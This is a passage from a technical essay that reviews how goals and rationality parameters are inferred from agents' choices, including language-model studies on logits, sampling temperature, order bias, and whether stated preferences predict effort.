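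The third row shows how much the score depends on the noise model. This agent pursues the true goal and makes the best move at least 90 percent of the time, but that goal scores only 2.4 on its behavior, compared with 37.8 for an optimal agent. Its mistakes are lapses, which are as common at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The model can explain the serious ones only with a low β, which makes it predict far too many minor ones. The search found a different reward function that scored 26.1. An observer who ranked goals by score would favor it over the true one by a factor of about 20 billion for an average run.

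A low score can therefore mean that the goal or the noise model is wrong. Suppose the coin in test B is on the left in half the runs and on the right in the rest, and the robot always turns left. The robot scores 0 for the coin. It may want something else that is always on the left, or it may want the coin but turn left out of habit. The behavior is the same in both cases, so the score is too. Searching over rewards can also make the habit look like a strongly held goal, because a reward for whatever is on the left gets the maximum score of 0.69 per run.

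Trying a second noise model helps in CliffWorld. An earlier measure by Orseau and colleagues assumes lapses instead, and with the right lapse rate, the true reward exactly describes the agents with random moves. But another ambiguity remains under any noise model. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect one outcome only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, when the coin always lies at the exit, the robot can get the coin only by reaching the exit, so it scores at least as high for the exit as for the coin, even if it wants only the coin.

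### Objections to the score

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern situations in which no behavior can be predicted from a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and the mouse scores 0 whatever it does. They point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but the problem is the choice of test. In test B, both turns are equally good for reaching the exit, so the robot scores 0 for the exit goal however it behaves, and an observer interested in that goal would need a different maze. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has none.

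A more serious objection concerns how narrowly to define a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and all three goals can predict the same path. In CliffWorld, when the goal region covered four squares, the optimal agent headed for the nearest of them. It scored 18.9 for the true reward, compared with 35.4 for the reward found by the search. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a reward for just the nearest squares is harder to earn, so earning it is stronger evidence. An observer who relied on the higher score could wrongly predict that the agent would stop heading for the goal region if someone blocked those squares.

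Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, predicting one mouse's move requires a model of what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They conclude that the score describes only how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps predict its behavior. Inferring a goal is difficult for an observer because the fit depends on the goal and the noise model together.

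Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that needs neither a candidate goal nor a value for β. It compares how likely a policy is to arise as a near-optimal response to some random reward function with how likely it is to arise from a less goal-directed process, such as choosing a policy at random. To estimate this, they trained a classifier on policies from randomly generated environments with ten states. The most useful feature was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was. Policies rated as more goal-directed tended not to. Half of the policies in this experiment were solutions to their reward functions and the other half were random, so the classifier had no examples of an agent that pursues a goal but makes mistakes.

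## Do language models err as the models assume?

An observer can probe a language model's goals by offering it choices, such as whether a robot should fetch a coin (answer A) or a gem (answer B). The Boltzmann formula looks ideal for this, because language models already use it to pick words. For every *token* in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word), the network computes a score called a *logit*. The software then draws the next token with probability

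P(i) = exp(z_i / t) / Σ_j exp(z_j / t)

where z_i is the logit of token i and t is the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as utilities and t as the scale of the noise. If the logit of A exceeds that of B by 1, the model gives answer A in 73 percent of its A-or-B answers at t = 1, and in 88 percent at t = 0.5.

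### A formula that always fits

This fit is no evidence about goals, because a network with random weights would fit just as well. To say anything about a goal, the observer must also assume that the logits follow the values the goal assigns:

z_A − z_B = κ [Q(A) − Q(B)]

The rationality coefficient is then β = κ/t. The user sets t, but κ depends on the network, so the sampling temperature alone does not determine β. At t = 0, the model always gives the answer with the highest logit, even if the logits are unrelated to the goal.

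Luce's axiom also holds automatically within a single prompt, because the odds of A to B depend only on the logits of A and B. But adding a third option changes the prompt, so the network recomputes every logit, and only experiments can show whether the odds stay the same.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and avoided those with a lower return and a higher risk. Yet adding a clearly inferior third investment or changing an option's place in the list could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference was more stable than its strength, so such choices are better evidence of which option a model favors than of how strongly it favors it. Any estimate of β depends on that strength.

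### Habits inherited from a reference model

Language models have habits of wording and position that they learned from text before anyone rewarded them for anything. A common training method deliberately preserves some of these habits. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a version that maximizes a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen *reference model*. The penalty is a weight λ times the KL divergence between the two models. The reference model is then a default policy of the kind described earlier, and the ideal policy for a reply o to a prompt p is

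π(o | p) = π_ref(o | p) exp(r(o) / λ) / Z(p)

where Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, this gives

log [π(A) / π(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / λ

The second term on the right is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. The first term is the habit.

Suppose the reference model answers A 82 percent of the time, a log-odds of 1.5, regardless of what A stands for. If the reward favors B by 1 unit and λ is 1, the trained model's log-odds are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it answers A 62 percent of the time. An observer who ignores the habit of answering A concludes that the model prefers A, whatever positive β they assume. With λ = 0.1, the log-odds are 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, so the model almost always answers B. When the reward favors neither answer, the model still answers A 82 percent of the time at every λ.

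*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and language models drew cards from four decks and learned from their winnings that two of the decks paid better in the long run. These two had the same expected return, and by the last ten rounds people chose them about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the one with rarer penalties, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 leaned toward the one with frequent small penalties. A Boltzmann agent that values only expected return would have split its choices evenly between them. The models may have had a preference about how often they were penalized, or a habit unrelated to the payoffs, and their choices alone are not enough to tell which.

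An observer who can run the reference model can subtract the habit. Bou and colleagues in effect do this, though they don't present their method that way. For each prompt, they generate one reply from the trained model, which they call the expert, and one from an untrained baseline. They then use the *Bradley–Terry model* (the Boltzmann formula for two options) with a fixed β to look for a reward that ranks the expert's replies higher.

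This likelihood seems out of place, because the expert never chose between the two replies. It turns out to be exactly right if the baseline is also the reference model and training reached the ideal policy. Given two replies x and y, one from each model, the probability that x is the expert's is

π(x) π_ref(y) / [π(x) π_ref(y) + π(y) π_ref(x)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)] / λ))

The reference probabilities of both replies appear in every product, so they cancel, along with the habits. In practice, training may not reach the ideal policy. Bou and colleagues also generated replies with settings that exclude improbable tokens, which the derivation doesn't allow for.

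Their main test used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, trained to avoid toxic language. The true reward was the score of a toxicity classifier, so they could check the inferred reward against it. They updated the inferred reward over five rounds of data. Training a fresh model on the reward from the first round produced repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words but was less coherent. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

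That is good evidence that the inferred reward was useful. Their check on its ambiguity is much weaker. They take a shrinking posterior as a sign that fewer rewards remain plausible, but with this likelihood and their Gaussian approximation, new data can only narrow the posterior. It would have narrowed even if the Bradley–Terry model had been wrong.

### How much of the error comes from sampling

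If the logits followed value and random sampling caused all the mistakes, β would be inversely proportional to the sampling temperature. Two studies varied the temperature and fitted β.

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, asked GPT-4o mini to guess which of two boxes a colored ball had come from. The prompts gave the mix of colors in each box and the chance of each box being used, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. They asked about 400 scenarios 20 times each, at three sampling temperatures. The more probable a box was, the more often the model chose it, and a logistic curve described the pattern well. The curve's fitted coefficient was practically infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.

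Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the coefficient, as predicted, but by a factor of only 1.48 instead of 2. A likely reason is that the logits were not proportional to expected utility.

The fit also hides one kind of error, a general preference for one side. Before fitting the curve, Huang and colleagues added a mirror image of every data point, with left and right exchanged, which makes the curve symmetric. If the scenarios favored the two boxes equally often, a model that always answered "left" would look exactly like one that answered at random.

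Helzner applied his measure of consistency, which is β on a fixed utility scale, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several gambles on colored balls to take, with 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. The table shows how much β changed when the sampling temperature rose by 1.

| Model | Task | Change in β | 90 percent interval |
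|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insurance claims | −25 | −52 to −7 |
| GPT-4o | Gambles | −38 | −72 to −10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insurance claims | −3 | −43 to +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gambles | −15 | −52 to +20 |

GPT-4o became less consistent at higher temperatures in both tasks. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that, with the insurance claims, he could have reliably detected only a change of about 36 or more, so he could have missed even an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

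The absolute values of β are more informative than the slopes. In the gambles, GPT-4o's estimated β was 110 at t = 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness. If sampling were the only source of error, that estimate should have been far higher than any other. Between t = 0.3 and t = 1.5, the temperature rose fivefold, but β fell only by about half, from 107 to 52. Helzner's prior, which puts 90 percent of its weight between 10 and 124, lowers very high estimates somewhat, but much of the apparent noise probably came from before the final draw. The model first wrote an assessment of each gamble, a second program turned these texts into numbers, and Helzner inferred the model's beliefs from those numbers. An error at any of these steps lowers the estimate of β, and such errors can be systematic.

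### When the order of the options decides

Suppose a model's logits favor the coin over the gem by 1, and also favor whichever object is listed first by 1.5. The table shows how often the model chooses the coin.

| Sampling temperature | Coin listed first | Gem listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

At a sampling temperature of t = 0, the model makes no random errors. But an observer who shuffles the order of the options without recording it will see an even split and estimate β as zero, so lowering the temperature has made the model look more random.

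Recording the order solves the problem in this example. At t = 1, the log-odds of choosing the coin are 2.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, which average to 1, the true preference. Averaging the choice rates instead gives 0.65, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.62. Averaging the log-odds recovers the true preference only if the bias shifts them by the same amount in opposite directions in the two orders.

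Real models are also both firm and inconsistent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between risky prospects, such as a 70 percent chance of $100. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and whether it stated the probabilities or listed past outcomes. Each model answered every version ten times at t = 1.

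The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff, and hardly reacted to order or framing. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often changed their choice when the order or the framing changed. But they usually repeated their answer when the prompt stayed the same, so much of their error was systematic. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference between the groups.

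Ge and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter model of risky choice with one β for gains and another for losses, each limited to between 0.01 and 1,000. Some of the results, for prompts that stated the probabilities, were:

| Model | β for gains | β for losses | Correlation with actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 0.87 |
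| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Taken literally, the last row means that GPT-4.1 chose carefully among gains and at random among losses. When the prompts listed past outcomes instead, the pattern reversed, with a β of 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses. The fitted model has no term for the order of the options, so a language model that always picked the first one would also get a β at the lower limit, and such an estimate doesn't have to mean random choice. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise, since several lie at the limits and the data don't always determine them.

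In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a stable ranking behind moral choices. They showed five models pairs of short stories, each about a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, so they didn't need repeated samples. Each model was given six sets of stories, with every pair in both orders, for 60 sets of choices in all.

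They tested each set against three standards. The loosest requires a single ranking in which the language model chooses the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. The second raises that rate to 90 percent, and only 8 sets met it. The third allows the language model to draw a different ranking for each choice, as in a general random utility model, and 13 sets met it.

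A Boltzmann agent with a fixed value for each option is a random utility agent, so it would meet the third standard at any β. The 47 sets that don't meet it therefore don't fit the Boltzmann model exactly, whatever β and values the observer chooses. Some of the departures may be small, since these probabilities contain no sampling error that would hide them.

Reversing the order of each pair changed a model's ranking, or the way its choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets of choices, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. An observer who averages over orders and stories to remove bias can therefore infer a consistent goal that doesn't describe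 any set of choices the model made.

All five models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning might make their rankings more stable, as Ge and colleagues' results suggest, but it also makes first-token probabilities less useful. After a model writes out its reasons, the logits of its answer probably reflect the conclusion it just reached more than the strength of its preference.

### Fitting the goal and the errors together

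Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, replace the single β with five behavioral parameters and infer them together with the goal. Their language models play games of several rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the prompt reveals. The probability of an action a in state s is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) [ (1 − ω) P_full(a | s) + ω P_one(a | s) ] + ε/n

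Each of the two component policies is a Boltzmann policy with an extra term for habit:

P_full(a | s) ∝ exp( β Q_full(s, a) + b × [1 if a repeats the last action, otherwise 0] )

P_one has the same form, with Q_one in place of Q_full. Q_full looks ahead to the end of the game with a discount factor γ, while Q_one counts only the immediate change in utility. The parameters are:

| Parameter | Meaning |
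|---|---|
| β | How closely choices follow the calculated values |
| γ | How much weight later rounds receive |
| ω | How often the model considers only the current round |
| b | Tendency to repeat the last action, or to avoid it if negative |
| ε | How often the model picks at random from all n actions |

A positive b represents the kind of habit that misled the observer in test C, where the maze robot repeated its last turn.

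The goal is a weighted sum of outcomes. If X is the model's own total earnings, Y the partner's, and E the effect on the environment,

U = (1/10) × [ w_m ((1 − h) X + h Y) − w_q |X − Y| + w_e E ]

The weights w_m, w_q and w_e are for money, equality and the environment, respectively, and h is the partner's share of the weight on money. Abels and colleagues fix the reward scale by requiring w_m + |w_q| + w_e = 1.

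In each round of all three games, each player receives 10 tokens and picks a number from 0 to 10. In the *public goods game*, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the *common-pool dilemma*, the players draw on a shared stock that regenerates but can collapse.

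Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Each model played under 24 personas, which were written instructions to care about certain outcomes, and once without one. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of them ten times to show how much their choices varied. Twenty-three of the personas corresponded to a definite set of weights, so for these the researchers could compare the inferred goal with the instructed one.

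The inferred weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game, but some individual results were far off. For the persona told to care only about the environment, the average inferred w_e was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The models may have pursued the instructed goal less in that game, or pursued it badly. The weights may also be hard to distinguish from behavior in that game.

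To see whether this flexibility was worthwhile, Abels and colleagues fitted the full model to three quarters of the scenarios at a time and predicted choices in the rest. They compared it with four restricted versions.

| Preferences | Behavior | Predictions compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| As instructed | Optimal planning, almost no noise | Generally worse |
| As instructed | Optimal planning, fitted β | Worse |
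| As instructed | All five parameters fitted | Worse |
| Fitted | Optimal planning, almost no noise | Worse on most or all measures |

Letting the inferred goal differ from the instructions improves predictions, even when the behavioral parameters are free to adjust (third row). Fitting the goal while assuming near-perfect choices predicts worse than the full model (last row). Part of that gap was predictable, because a model that assigns almost no probability to mistakes gets a very poor likelihood whenever one occurs. But the full model also predicted the most probable action more accurately.

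The study does not include the ordinary Boltzmann model, which would combine fitted preferences with optimal planning and a fitted β. That comparison matters most for choosing a noise model. The second row comes closest, but it holds the preferences at their instructed values, so its poor result could come from assuming the wrong goal. The study therefore supports modeling errors in some form, but it does not show that short-sighted planning, habit and lapses improve on β alone.

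Abels and colleagues then moved the fitted goal and behavioral parameters from one game to another without adjustment, and compared the resulting model with an optimal planner that knew the instructed goal. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the planner. It always assigned a higher probability to the observed choices, largely because the planner allowed for almost no mistakes. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. These results look better than the evidence on people, whose β in one task poorly predicted their β in another. But the language-model study transferred the goal and behavioral parameters together, so it doesn't show whether β itself carried over.

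Abels and colleagues state that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. For example, suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies whatever the model contributed in the previous round. Contributing a token loses the model 0.6 tokens now and gains it 0.8 in the next round. A selfish model will contribute if its discount factor is above 0.75, but so will a model that considers only the current round if the partner's earnings get more than 43 percent of the total weight it puts on both players' earnings.

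In the final round, the partner has no later chance to repay a contribution, so the selfish planner should stop contributing while the generous model should continue. But a selfish planner with a strong enough habit of repeating its last action would also continue. A single-round game rules out this explanation because there is no earlier action to repeat. The study included games of one to five rounds, which helps to tell such explanations apart.

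When the data fit more than one explanation, the priors influence the answer. Abels and colleagues chose priors that favor full planning, few lapses and a high β, so their method is more likely to attribute an ambiguous choice to the model's preferences than to an error. This is a reasonable assumption, and a normative one in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Choices that do not predict behavior elsewhere

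Abels and colleagues also gave the three models 15 standard tests of preference, mostly adapted from economics and psychology, that involve one-off decisions such as how to divide money with a passive recipient. Without a persona, all three models valued the other party's money about as much as their own in these tests but gave it almost no weight in the games. Preferences fitted to the tests predicted that the models would earn less in the games than they did, even in final rounds. Poor planning can't explain a gap in the final round, so either the models' preferences depended on the setting or the assumed utility function missed something in the tests, the games, or both.

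Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a wider gap in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They fitted a utility to every outcome, separately for each model and each of four subject areas. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent in every case.

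This is strong evidence of a consistent ranking, but it doesn't favor the Boltzmann formula. Zhou and Ackerman used normally distributed noise, as in the probit model, and they checked only whether the fitted model predicted the right choice. Many noise models would pass that test, as with the maze agents in Brown and Young's experiment.

They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. For each task, the model wrote one text for an outcome it ranked highly and another for one it ranked low. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

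| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2 percent |
| Explicit instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8 percent |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 percent |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5 percent |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. The second shows that the models could have written better texts and that the judges could tell the difference. In the last, the models wrote worse texts for harmful causes even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which suggests that the models didn't simply ignore the promised outcomes.

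An agent that wanted the highly ranked outcomes and believed that a better text made them more likely should have tried harder for them. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have been equally driven to write well whatever was at stake. In the second case, an observer could keep the inferred goal by setting β close to zero for writing tasks. But the observer could then no longer use the goal to predict the texts, and the harmful causes would remain unexplained. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings.
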